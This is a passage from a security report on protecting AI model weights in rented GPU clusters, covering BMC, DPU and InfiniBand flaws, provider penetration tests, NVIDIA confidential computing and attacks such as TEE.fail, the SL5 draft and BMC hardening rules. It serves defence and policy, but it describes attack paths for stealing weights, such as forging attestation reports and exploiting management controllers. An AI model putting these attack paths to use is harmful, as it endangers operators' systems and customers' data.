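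The descriptions of both NVIDIA flaws mention "information disclosure" without specifying the information. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) gives the Hopper flaw a score of 8.1, with a low impact on confidentiality. A flaw known to expose 640 GB of accelerator memory would probably have a higher confidentiality rating.

A management controller might still be able to read that memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a DC-SCM module, as a PCIe device, might be configurable to read HBM. The paper describes this as a possible way to check how chips are used, but doesn't demonstrate it. Buyers would benefit from asking vendors whether their own modules can do this.

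### Network cards that are also computers

The processors on a BlueField data processing unit (DPU) control the traffic in what NVIDIA calls DPU mode. Cloud providers use these processors to run firewalls and keep customers' networks apart. This protection fails if a customer can take control of the card.

In NVIDIA's DPU mode, the host's administrator is trusted by default and can reach the card's processors from the host. That makes sense when one company owns everything. But a customer who rents a whole server usually gets root on it, and so becomes that trusted administrator. Nanos and colleagues point out that the customer may then be able to reach the firewall meant to restrict them.

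NVIDIA's alternative, zero-trust mode, disables this path and restricts the host's ability to replace the card's firmware. In an initial check of a handful of providers, SemiAnalysis found at least one server with the path still open.

In July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed two flaws in the command interface of its BlueField network cards and the simpler ConnectX cards. An attacker needs only access to a virtual function, which is a share of a network card that a virtual machine can use as if it were a whole card. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), crafted input may then let the attacker run code on the card, and the flaw has a severity score of 9.0. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) describes the other, similar flaw and lists the BlueField versions that fix it.

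Another flaw with a score of 9.0, CVE-2026-65094, affects the BlueField-3 software that provides virtual network devices. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* explains that an attacker could write data to memory locations of their choice and so run code. NVIDIA released patches on 28 July, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026).

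Severity scores can understate the risk of a flaw in a rented cluster. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) describes an older flaw that allows code execution through the cards' management interface. Its score is 6.7, partly because the attacker needs high privileges, but a customer with root on a rented server may have those privileges from the first day.

These DPU flaws are in the card, and their descriptions include nothing about accelerator memory. But DPUs deserve more attention than power shelves, because weights loaded from storage can pass through a DPU.

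### Switches and InfiniBand keys

The switches have also had flaws. In August 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) listed vulnerabilities in NVOS and in Cumulus Linux, the operating system on the GB300 rack's management switch. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) describes two of the Cumulus flaws, both of high severity. One lets an attacker gain higher privileges, and the other is a buffer overflow in the code that reads messages from neighbouring network devices. NVIDIA has released updates. A week later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) reported vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager, which administrators use to run InfiniBand networks.

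Ethernet networks usually keep customers apart with virtual networks. InfiniBand instead relies on keys, which are numbers that a device must present or hold to do certain things. These keys control access but don't encrypt the traffic.

| Key | What it protects |
|---|---|
| P_Key (partition key) | Decides which machines can see each other |
| M_Key (management key) | Stops an unauthorised machine from changing a device's network settings |
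| SA_Key | Protects sensitive requests to the network's central directory, such as adding or removing an entry |
| VS_Key | Restricts the vendor's diagnostic tools |
| L_Key and R_Key | Protect a machine's memory when other machines read or write it directly over the network |

Nanos and colleagues describe two providers that did not configure their keys correctly. The first had created a separate partition for the customer but left the default partition active, and had not configured the SA_Key correctly. From their own cluster, the testers could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which belonged to other customers. The testers stopped there and told the provider what to fix, so it is unclear what else they could have reached.

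The second provider had set no M_Key, which it blamed on the rush to get the machines ready for testing. It had also put the testers' servers in both a private partition and the default one. The testers could see 80 machines on the network, but a basic connection test between their own four failed. A customer's complaint about the broken connection might have led the provider to the security problem as well.

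At least one such finding came from an earlier round of tests, in November 2025. The provider's marketing team said that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of that year and twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword the finding, but SemiAnalysis kept it.

The problems at both providers involved the keys that control visibility and administration. SemiAnalysis doesn't report reading another machine's memory over InfiniBand.

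### Which failures came from the management layer?

SemiAnalysis extensively tested 32 clusters from the 25 providers. The testers worked from a customer's position, looking for outdated software and bad settings, and used only flaws that were already public. They told the providers what they found, and either checked each fix themselves or got written confirmation of it.

Their findings come from several layers of the system:

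| Cause | What the testers could see or do | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| BMC networks open to customers | See information about other customers | Management |
| Missing or wrong InfiniBand keys | List other customers' machines | Management |
| DPU left in its default mode | Find an open path to the card's processors | Management |
| Excessive access rights on a monitoring system | Read every customer's logs and metrics | Monitoring software |
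| Outdated container software | Get root on the virtual machine around the container | Containers |
| Badly configured Kubernetes | Run code in another customer's environment | Kubernetes |

Containers keep programs apart on a shared operating system, and Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a cluster. At one provider, several customers shared the central Kubernetes services, against the advice of the company that makes the software. Much of the software was more than two years out of date. Testers found three possible ways into other customers' environments and demonstrated one between two of their own accounts. Another customer on that cluster was selling access to open-weight AI models.

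The container problem was CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that lets someone who can run their own container image get root on the host. NVIDIA had already fixed it, but some providers hadn't installed the fix. Where each container ran inside a virtual machine, the testers didn't try to break out of the virtual machine.

The monitoring failure came from an access key for the monitoring database that could read everyone's records, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. It may look like a management problem because the system showed how busy the GPUs and NVLink connections were. That information could reveal a lot about a laboratory's work, but it doesn't include the weights.

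So SemiAnalysis got information about other customers through the management layer and gained control through Kubernetes. This result probably understates the danger of an open BMC network, because the testers don't describe trying to take over another customer's server through its BMC. An attacker who tried could gain far more than a list of machines.

It is hard to tell how common these failures are. SemiAnalysis lists open BMC networks without saying how many providers had them, and the providers it tested had volunteered their clusters. It also has a commercial interest, since it rates GPU clouds and sells research about them.

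### What the last customer left behind

Bare-metal rental removes the risk from other customers on the same machine but creates one from earlier customers. An earlier customer with root access may have changed the firmware, and such a change survives a reinstall of the operating system.

Eclypsium studied this problem in 2019 in work known as Cloudborne, which Moore lists among the earlier research on BMCs. In *Penetrating Machine Learning Servers via Exploiting BMC Vulnerability* (2024), Liu, Qiu and colleagues used a BMC flaw to install a backdoor in a host's operating system and get root. They could then read data in the server's memory, and reinstalling the operating system didn't remove their changes to the BMC. They studied machine-learning servers, but their method worked through the host, as it would on any other server.

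Each DPU is one more computer the provider has to clean. With the default settings, a customer may be able to change a BlueField card's software without exploiting a flaw, because NVIDIA's documented procedure lets the host install a complete new system on the card.

Nanos and colleagues list the lack of automated hardware, firmware and operating system installation as a common design mistake at neoclouds. Providers without this automation tend to pass machines from one customer to the next without rebuilding them from scratch. Nanos and colleagues also recommend reinstalling the DPU's system and firmware between customers.

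A frontier laboratory that leases a newly built cluster for several years is less exposed to risks from earlier users than a start-up renting by the hour, since it may be the cluster's first customer. It would still have to consider replacement servers and parts, which may have been used by others before.

### Who controls the management layer?

A laboratory that owns its servers can decide who can access the BMCs, which firmware runs on them and when to update it. It also has to do that work for every server, switch and power shelf, and it still depends on the manufacturers for fixes.

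Many laboratories rent at least some of their capacity. Nanos and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that rent GPUs from neoclouds. Nanos and colleagues also report that frontier laboratories take bare-metal clusters, insist on zero-trust policies, and generally limit the provider to read-only access.

How much a limit on the provider's staff access protects the weights depends on which systems it covers. If staff have read-only accounts on the operating system but administrator accounts on the BMCs, they can probably still take over the servers. Somebody also has to restart failed machines and update their firmware, so a laboratory needs to decide who holds the BMC, switch and DPU accounts, as well as who can log in to Linux.

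Who should hold the BMC accounts depends on whether the cluster is shared or dedicated. SemiAnalysis warns providers never to give customers access to a shared BMC network, because one customer could then reach another's servers. If a laboratory is the cluster's only customer, it could hold the accounts itself, provided that the management network is also separate.

A large cloud company normally doesn't give customers access to the management layer, which often runs on hardware the company designed. The laboratory has less to run but can also inspect less, so it has to trust the company's staff and procedures. A large company's systems can still be inconsistent. SemiAnalysis gave Microsoft's Azure one of its higher ratings, but found an outdated NVIDIA driver in the Azure environments it tested, even though one of them passed its minimum version checks for container software.

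## Does confidential computing protect weights from the management layer?

A laboratory that rents its servers must trust whoever runs the management layer. Confidential computing is supposed to reduce the need for that trust by keeping the weights secret even from someone who controls the BMC and the host's operating system. Researchers who examined NVIDIA's version from the host found that it leaked technical details, but they found no leak of weights. Physical attacks have been more serious. In 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to forge the proof that a server's protection was on.

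### How the weights get in

An NVIDIA accelerator can't provide this protection by itself. It needs a server processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory and keeps the host's own software out of it. The result is called a confidential virtual machine.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the company's design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed many details that NVIDIA hadn't published. In outline, weights reach the accelerator like this:

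1. The operator turns on confidential mode and resets the accelerator. The accelerator wipes its memory and sets up a firewall that keeps the host out of most of it.
2. The accelerator checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of its firmware before running it.
3. The accelerator and its driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agree on a secret key using SPDM. The host passes their messages along but can't work out the key.
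4. The accelerator sends an attestation report with up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The signature on the report traces back to a key that NVIDIA burned into the chip. A verifier compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the chip's certificates.
5. The owner of the weights checks this report and a similar one from the processor, then releases the decryption key to the virtual machine.
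6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again with keys derived from step 3, and puts them in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The accelerator copies them from there and decrypts them behind its firewall.

The host can read the bounce buffer, but the buffer contains only encrypted data. The keys for this traffic are lost when the virtual machine shuts down or the accelerator resets.

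The owner's key goes to the virtual machine, which handles the weights before the accelerator does. If the processor's protection fails, an attacker may be able to steal the weights before they reach the accelerator's firewall.

### What the BMC can still do

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that, in confidential mode, the accelerator blocks every management path that could reach a customer's data. It also disables JTAG and the performance counters that could partly reveal what it is computing.

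The BMC keeps some of its usual powers. According to an older NVIDIA white paper on the H100, it can also turn confidential mode on and off.

| What the BMC can do | What happens in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Cut the power | The work stops. The design doesn't try to prevent this. |
| Read the accelerator's sensors | The accelerator gives only anonymous information about its health. |
| Send the accelerator new firmware | The accelerator runs it only if NVIDIA signed it, and attestation reveals the version. |
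| Turn confidential mode off | The accelerator has to reset, and blocks access to its memory until it has wiped it. |
| Take over the host's operating system | The attacker finds the weights only in encrypted form. |

The last row is the biggest change from an ordinary server. Taking over the host through the BMC's remote keyboard no longer gives the attacker readable weights, because the design treats the host as hostile. The attacker must also get into the confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who does so defeats the accelerator's protection too, since the virtual machine holds the sensitive data and fully controls the accelerator. A flaw in the laboratory's own software inside that machine could let an attacker in.

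The protection also depends on someone checking the attestation reports. If an attacker turns confidential mode off and the operator loads the weights without this check, the weights end up on an unprotected accelerator.

### What independent researchers found

The claim that the accelerator blocks access from the BMC comes from NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues, of IBM and Ohio State University, assumed an attacker who could use the BMC, but in the experiments they report, they tested an H100 from the host, over PCIe.

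Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million locations in the part of the accelerator that holds its control settings. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of these returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. The firewall hides nearly everything, but NVIDIA hasn't published what those 1,042 locations do, and the researchers asked it to.

They then examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the accelerator. NVIDIA's software encrypted the contents of management commands but left much of their metadata readable, such as their place in the queue. The duration of some transfers also revealed their size. A hostile host could use these leaks to infer what the accelerator was doing, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some commands. The researchers reported all of this to NVIDIA.

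None of these leaks exposes weights. However, weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its accelerators, and important parts of CUDA are closed source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch encryption keys but couldn't see exactly how it used them, so they rated the security of that route as unknown.

The test used one accelerator, whereas a frontier model needs many. Hopper's eight-GPU mode gives all eight GPUs to one customer and treats the unencrypted NVLink connections between them as private.

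Newer Blackwell servers can instead divide their accelerators among several customers who share the same NVLink switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) tested this on NVIDIA's B300. Customers could verify their accelerators, but not the software that manages the switches or the routes it had set up. The host runs that software, so attestation doesn't yet cover this part of the management layer. Blackwell's NVLink encryption should still keep misrouted data unreadable.

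These modes cover up to eight accelerators in one virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that in the next generation, protection will cover a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Data that leaves the virtual machine for an ordinary network needs its own encryption, which software usually provides.

### Tapping the wires

Encrypting PCIe traffic blocks an older kind of theft, in which someone records the traffic and reconstructs a model from it. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with an attack called Hermes. According to the paper's title, the copy had "lossless inference accuracy", meaning that it worked as well as the original. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that engineers commonly connect PCIe analysers, which can make such recordings, between a host and a device to debug new chips. In confidential mode, an analyser would record only encrypted data.

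In 2025, researchers turned to the connection between the server's processor and its memory. Three attacks put a device called an interposer on that connection:

| Attack | Memory it targets | Demonstrated effect on accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4, in older servers | None; it attacks the host's processor |
| Battering RAM | DDR4, in older servers | None; it attacks the host's processor |
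| TEE.fail | DDR5, in newer servers | Passes NVIDIA's attestation with no protection running |

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all need physical access to the server. Battering RAM uses the $50 device described earlier, which gets past start-up checks on memory. Intel (2025) says WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation Xeon servers, while TEE.fail extended WireTap to three newer lines, including Xeon 6.

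In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Besides the interposer, the attacker needs control of the host's operating system.

TEE.fail exploits the fact that these processors produce the same encrypted result whenever they write the same data to the same memory address. An attacker who records the memory traffic can recognise these repeats and use them to work out a secret without breaking the encryption. The researchers used this method on a fully updated machine to recover a key that Intel's attestation depends on. With that key, they could sign false reports that made an unprotected machine appear protected.

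The researchers then presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation report from another computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running GPU workloads with no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have an extra feature for hiding encrypted memory from the host's software.

TEE.fail endangers model weights at step 5, when the owner decides whether to release the key. An owner who trusts a forged report could send the key to a machine the thief can read. The attack didn't read an accelerator's memory.

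Intel (2026) offers a service that verifies a virtual machine and its NVIDIA accelerators in one process. This should make it harder to mix reports from unrelated machines, but TEE.fail can still forge the processor's half of the evidence.

Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said that a microcode update, the usual way to patch a processor, can't change how its current processors encrypt memory.

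NVIDIA's paper lists stopping interposers on both PCIe and DDR memory as a goal, and excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But NVIDIA relies on Intel or AMD to protect the host's memory, and neither company promises to stop an interposer there. A customer who read only NVIDIA's paper could easily overestimate how well the host's memory is protected.

Attestation also doesn't normally show where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an operator with physical custody could move a workload to hardware in an uncontrolled building without the customer being able to tell. Some services now accept reports only from machines in verified locations, or from a list of approved processors. A laboratory with a stable fleet of known servers could do the same. This would block a substituted machine, but it wouldn't protect against someone who taps a server on the list.

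A BMC can't install any of these taps. They matter when an attacker can bribe a technician or tamper with a delivery, which anyone aiming for the top security levels has to assume. The software-only attack on AMD's older Milan processors showed that attestation secrets can also leak without physical access.

### What the SL5 draft asks of future accelerators

The first draft of the SL5 standard, from March 2026, calls for accelerators that can protect weights without relying on the host's processor. Thiergart and colleagues write that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment on that processor, and TEE.fail is good evidence for this. They also write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which is slightly too broad because NVIDIA says it aims to stop basic ones.

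The draft's main requirements compare with NVIDIA's current design as follows:

| What the draft asks for | NVIDIA's current design |
|---|---|
| The accelerator decides which of its memory the host can reach, and the host can't override it | Depends on the processor, according to the draft |
| Encryption on the links between accelerators | Blackwell encrypts NVLink; Hopper doesn't |
| Only manufacturer-signed firmware, even if an attacker fully controls the host | NVIDIA says Hopper and Blackwell do this |
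| A signature check on all code that runs on the accelerator | Depends on the processor, according to the draft |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks |

Besides encrypting the links, the system has to protect data as it enters and leaves the accelerator. Under the draft, the accelerator would cut off the host's access before decrypting anything and finish encrypting its output before restoring that access. Accelerators would also verify one another directly, without relying on the host.

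Tamper protection has to cover the cores and memory because the weights are readable there. Jain and colleagues say NVIDIA's accelerators don't encrypt HBM because encryption would slow every access too much. The draft suggests that an accelerator could erase sensitive data when it detects tampering. Gu and colleagues describe opening a chip package to probe its memory as difficult and likely to destroy the chip, so a thief would probably try easier methods first. But an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion could afford to ruin quite a few chips while learning how to do it.

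Laboratories can't add these features to chips they have already bought. Under the draft, they should approach manufacturers while the chips are still being designed, and test a sample of the finished accelerators before accepting delivery. The group behind the draft wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, but lists whether suitable accelerators will be available in time as an open question.

### When permitted operations leak data together

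An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels. Checking the signature on every kernel does not prevent what the draft calls composition attacks. Each kernel may be safe by itself, but an attacker who controls their order could combine them in a way their developers never intended.

For example, suppose one approved kernel copies numbers between areas of memory, and another sends finished results out. If an attacker could get the first kernel to copy weights into the results area, the second would send them out. Both kernels would be unaltered and have valid signatures.

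Thiergart and colleagues say current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. They name two possible remedies:

- **Checking the sequence.** The accelerator's firmware runs operations only in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this and also removes the host's processor from the parts that the owner has to trust. A laboratory would need the manufacturer to build this in.
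- **Fusing the kernels.** The laboratory merges many small operations into a few larger ones, then verifies that these don't leak data separately or in combination. It can do this without the manufacturer's help, but its own software may become more complicated.

Sequence checking suits work that repeats the same steps, such as serving a finished model. It is probably harder to apply to research, where people constantly change what they run. The draft leaves open whether either approach is practical for training, fine-tuning or studying a model's internal workings.

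### Speed and use in 2026

The slowdown from confidential computing depends mostly on how much data moves between the host and the accelerator. Once the weights are in accelerator memory, the arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. NVIDIA reports that Blackwell serves models at up to 98% of its unprotected speed, but that is a vendor's best case. Jain and colleagues report a less favorable figure of 10–20% extra delay.

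Loading the weights slows down more, because all of them must be encrypted on their way to the accelerator. *Confidential LLM Inference* identifies these transfers as one of the main sources of overhead in the H100's confidential mode. The delay should be tolerable for a service that loads its model once and runs it for days.

Much of the delay comes from the bounce buffer, since software has to encrypt the data and copy it an extra time. A newer method encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware and lets the accelerator reach the virtual machine's memory directly. The processor, the accelerator and any PCIe switch between them all have to support it. Blackwell has the hardware, but according to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for a recent NVIDIA driver still listed only the bounce buffer. Linux gained its first support for the newer method in February 2026.

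These figures are for serving models. Training also moves data constantly between accelerators and writes frequent checkpoints, so its cost could be quite different.

Companies can already rent some of this hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* reported in September 2025 that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered the H100 in confidential mode.

Evidence about the frontier laboratories is less direct. Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference in 2025, but the design doesn't show how much of Anthropic's service uses it. The SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but states that acknowledgment doesn't imply endorsement. Jain and colleagues think most AI services run without this protection, but their view is about the industry in general and doesn't show what any one laboratory does.

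## What do operators, vendors and standards do about these interfaces?

Operators have had sound advice on protecting BMCs since 2013, when a US government alert, now in CISA's archive, recommended accepting IPMI commands only from specific management addresses and using a separate network segment. Moore's scans show that many operators still don't follow this advice. Some large cloud companies have redesigned their servers to depend less on the BMC, but most buyers can't. The US rules that cover BMCs bind federal agencies and, indirectly, some of their suppliers, so an AI laboratory that rents or owns servers for its own work mostly decides for itself how to protect their BMCs.

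### The main measures

In June 2023, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published joint guidance on protecting BMCs (CISA, 2023). Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said that organisations often overlook these defences (NSA, 2023). Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* quotes most of the advice. Moore's 2026 slides give a shorter list of six measures in order of priority.

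| Measure | NSA and CISA, 2023 | Moore, 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate management network | Put BMCs on their own virtual network and limit or block internet access | Use a dedicated network port (ranked sixth) | Keeps outsiders away from the BMC's login |
| IPMI off, Redfish only | No specific advice beyond following the vendor's hardening guide | Ranked first, and repeated as fourth | Removes the password-code flaw and many others |
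| Host's local channel closed | No specific advice beyond the vendor's guide | Ranked second | Stops someone with root on the host from reconfiguring the BMC |
| Unique credentials | Replace factory passwords and give each administrator an account | Use a different username and password on every device (ranked third) | One guessed password opens only one BMC |
| Controllers isolated from each other | One virtual network for all BMCs | One for each device, where possible (ranked fifth) | Stops an attacker from moving from one BMC to the next |
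| Updates and monitoring | Check for updates monthly or quarterly, and inspect firmware for changes | Not on the list | Closes known flaws and may reveal an implant |

The lists differ partly because Moore's team had just found flaws that attackers can exploit without logging in. A strong password doesn't protect against those flaws, and a shared virtual network lets one compromised BMC attack all the others. runZero separately advises a formal patching process and closer monitoring, so Moore's omission of updates isn't a disagreement.

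Turning off IPMI is probably the best single step, because it removes a flaw that no patch can fix. But it doesn't make Redfish, the remaining interface, safe. The first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws was in Redfish. Redfish also depends on certificates for its encryption, and Moore's public scan found 13,669 hosts using a private key that anyone can extract from the vendor's firmware. An attacker with such a key could impersonate the BMC to an administrator, so operators who move to Redfish need to install their own certificates.

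Operators also need to look for other services. SNMP, an older monitoring protocol, answered on 22,776 hosts in the same scan. In Huawei's openUBMC firmware, Moore found a factory SNMP key that gives full administrator rights. An attacker who has the key needs only network access to the BMC, and resetting the administrator's password doesn't change the key. Moore rates the flaw as high risk, and runZero had listed no fixed version by early December.

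Closing the host's local channel is somewhat less convenient for the operator, since software on the host can no longer manage the BMC. Moore also suggests blocking the host's drivers for the channel, but this is a weaker defence because someone with root can usually load the drivers again. On older ASPEED chips, the operator has to close the Pantsdown bridges separately.

Unique credentials are hard to maintain. Moore found 1,442 Dell controllers that still had the factory password printed in the manual. Of the 694 HPE controllers with factory passwords, 490 were in blade servers. Administrators set these up through a shared enclosure, so they may never have logged in to each controller. Most BMCs also don't connect to a company's central account system, according to Industrial Cyber. When an administrator leaves, somebody has to remove their access from the BMCs separately.

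A different username on each device makes password codes harder to request, although the AMI firmware that NVIDIA studied gave valid usernames away.

NVIDIA recommends adding BMC events to the logs that security staff already monitor, and looking for changes in firmware, settings and login behaviour. The NSA and CISA warn that antivirus and similar tools on the host are ineffective against a compromised BMC. They add that even if a server has a TPM, a security chip that can record start-up measurements, the TPM may not collect any from the BMC. They advise putting sensitive work on servers that check the firmware of both the BMC and the host.

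An implant could alter logs stored on the BMC. Sending them to another machine as they are written would at least preserve what the BMC recorded before the break-in.

### Designs that rely less on the BMC

**Amazon's Nitro** moves networking, storage and control of the server from the host to cards that Amazon designed. Amazon's white paper *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (2022) describes a separate chip on the motherboard that controls access to the firmware flash and the low-speed management buses. It also sits on the PCIe link between the BMC and the host's processor, so Amazon can block that link on servers in use.

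Amazon's Nitro design removes several of the routes between host and BMC, including ways for a customer with root to change the firmware. Amazon also says its staff cannot log in to these hosts or read customers' memory. The design keeps a BMC and makes the Nitro cards at least as sensitive as the BMC was. Customers have to trust Amazon's hardware and the people who update it. NCC Group, a security company that Amazon hired to review the design, reported in 2023 that it found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims.

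**Google's Titan**, a root-of-trust chip the company described in 2017, sits between the start-up flash and the component that reads it first, which may be the BMC. Titan keeps the machine from starting until it has checked the firmware's signature, so an attacker who rewrites the flash should be unable to run the altered firmware. It does not remove the BMC's remote-control functions or fix any flaws in its genuine firmware.

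OpenBMC is open-source BMC firmware, so a server maker can inspect the code, leave out features such as IPMI, and fix a flaw without waiting for a firmware company. But a BMC running OpenBMC is still a full Linux computer with network services and broad control over its host.

Moore expects OpenBMC to become the usual choice, so the critical flaws that runZero disclosed in September 2026 matter well beyond one manufacturer. The disclosure came five years after Google's researchers reported a login bypass in the same project. As with EDK II, publishing the code didn't ensure that anyone found the flaws before the software was widely used.

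**Oxide**, an American company that designs complete racks, went further and replaced the BMC in each of its servers with a service processor, a microcontroller that runs Hubris. Oxide wrote this small operating system in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Hubris runs a fixed set of programs, each confined to its own memory. A separate root-of-trust chip checks the service processor's firmware.

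Oxide's design leaves far less code to attack, because it removes Linux, IPMI and the remote graphical screen from the management controller, and with them much of the code in which researchers have found flaws. The controller, which Oxide calls a service processor, can still switch the server on and off, monitor its temperature, provide a text console and replace the host's start-up firmware, so an attacker who took control of it could still do serious harm.

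Few AI laboratories can simply adopt one of these designs. Nitro and Titan belong to companies that build for their own data centres, and Oxide designed its first racks around AMD server processors, without accelerators. A laboratory that buys NVIDIA's accelerator boards also gets the HMC on them, whatever it does about the BMC on the motherboard.

### The cost of patching and the need for recovery

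Updating a BMC can interrupt the server's work. The joint guidance, as quoted by the server maker SoftIron, says that some servers need a full restart afterwards, while others can restart the BMC alone. The NSA and CISA suggest updating during planned maintenance. Dell advises installing every new BMC and start-up firmware release, even when the release notes don't mention a security fix. In a cluster where one training run uses thousands of accelerators, following Dell's advice could require frequent pauses or many spare servers.

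The operator also has to wait while the server maker adapts a fix in shared firmware to its own boards and tests it. One example is CVE-2021-39296, a login bypass in OpenBMC that let an attacker who could send IPMI messages to the BMC get root access to it. Moore dates the flaw's publication to September 2021. Intel's *Integrated BMC and OpenBMC Firmware Advisory* (2023) announced updates for Intel's affected products in February 2023, about 17 months later.

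Server makers may have to track flaws in the same firmware for years. Eviden's *AMI MegaRAC BMC Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers a series of flaws, the first three of which were reported in December 2022. By June 2025, the bulletin had reached version 2.14 and listed 39 CVE numbers. This history shows how much work a server maker takes on when it uses another company's firmware, though it doesn't show that Eviden's customers were unprotected all that time.

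Some controllers may never get another fix. In Moore's corporate sample, more than half of the HPE controllers that gave out an administrator's password code were iLO 4, and HPE has released its last firmware for that generation. Owners can restrict access to these controllers or replace the servers.

Large data centres depend on remote management, even though removing it entirely would be safer. Without it, a technician would have to visit each server that stopped responding. Facebook lost remote access in October 2021, when a mistake during maintenance disconnected its data centres and the out-of-band network also failed. It had to send engineers to the buildings, where its own physical security slowed them down.

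An operator therefore needs a management network that attackers can't reach but that still works when the main network fails. These goals can conflict when administrators can log in to the BMCs only through a central login service, because an outage of that service can lock them out when they most need access. A sealed emergency account can solve this, but it adds another powerful password to protect.

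### What the rules require

CISA's June 2023 directive, *BOD 23-02*, lists HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC among the interfaces it covers. Federal civilian agencies have 14 days after discovering an exposed interface to take it off the public internet or put access controls in front of it. CISA prefers controls on a separate device, since an attacker who takes over the BMC could bypass controls that run on it.

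The directive doesn't require agencies to turn off IPMI or isolate BMCs from each other. CISA accepts a firewall or a virtual network as a way to remove an interface from the internet, and one of its approved examples lets users reach the interface from inside the agency's network. An agency could comply and still have the kind of internal exposure that Moore measured at companies.

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets patching deadlines according to whether a device is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of exploited flaws, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain total or partial control. Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026.

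The shortest deadline is three days, but two summaries differ on when an agency must also check for a break-in. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), describes this duty for flaws that meet all four conditions. The security company Tenable, in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), describes it for any flaw in the catalogue that gives an attacker total control, even on a device that isn't publicly exposed. Tenable covers the directive's table of deadlines in more detail, so its reading is probably more exact. If so, agencies would have three days to fix the exploited AMI flaw, CVE-2024-54085, even on a BMC deep inside their network.

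That is far faster than the monthly or quarterly update checks that CISA recommended for BMCs in 2023. Wiley Rein calls the new timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws without a patch. Many of the flaws runZero found had no patch in early December, and the IPMI password flaw will never have one. But few flaws should need such speed. According to Tenable, CISA's first analysis at a large agency put only 1% of cases in the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

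Companies already struggle to meet longer deadlines. Tenable cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix was 43 days. These figures cover all kinds of systems, and BMCs may well do worse because security teams often overlook them.

Neither directive applies to a private laboratory's own systems. Federal requirements can still apply to cloud providers through FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use. It announced in June that, from 7 December 2026, certified services must follow patching rules that meet the directive's deadlines. Providers that don't comply by 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. This may improve a provider's general practices, but a cluster that a laboratory rents for training does not have to be part of a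 certified service.

### The SL5 draft and laboratories' commitments

The SL5 draft is voluntary and doesn't mention BMCs, IPMI, Redfish or management networks. Thiergart and colleagues specify start-up checks for accelerators. For other components, they refer to existing frameworks such as CNSSI 1253, a US standard for national security systems, which requires these checks on every component that supports them. That requirement might not cover components where the server maker hasn't turned the feature on, as on Supermicro's X12STL-F.

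The draft leaves this out because it covers only measures that need years of preparation, and an operator can turn off IPMI much sooner than it can build a shielded data centre. But a better BMC design also takes years, so a laboratory that wants one by 2028 or 2029 would have to approach server makers about now, as the draft advises for accelerators.

Several of the draft's general rules would affect BMCs anyway. Its SL5 network has no external connections, which would keep the BMCs off the internet. The draft puts systems that handle the most sensitive weights in isolated zones called Weight Enclaves and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. A management network shared by two enclaves would seem to break that rule.

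The draft also makes repairs by hand harder to arrange, because two people with the highest internal clearance must be present in the protected area and must escort any visiting technician. Each remote repair avoids one of these visits. Operators of the most secure sites may therefore depend on remote management more than other operators do, and have more reason to secure it.

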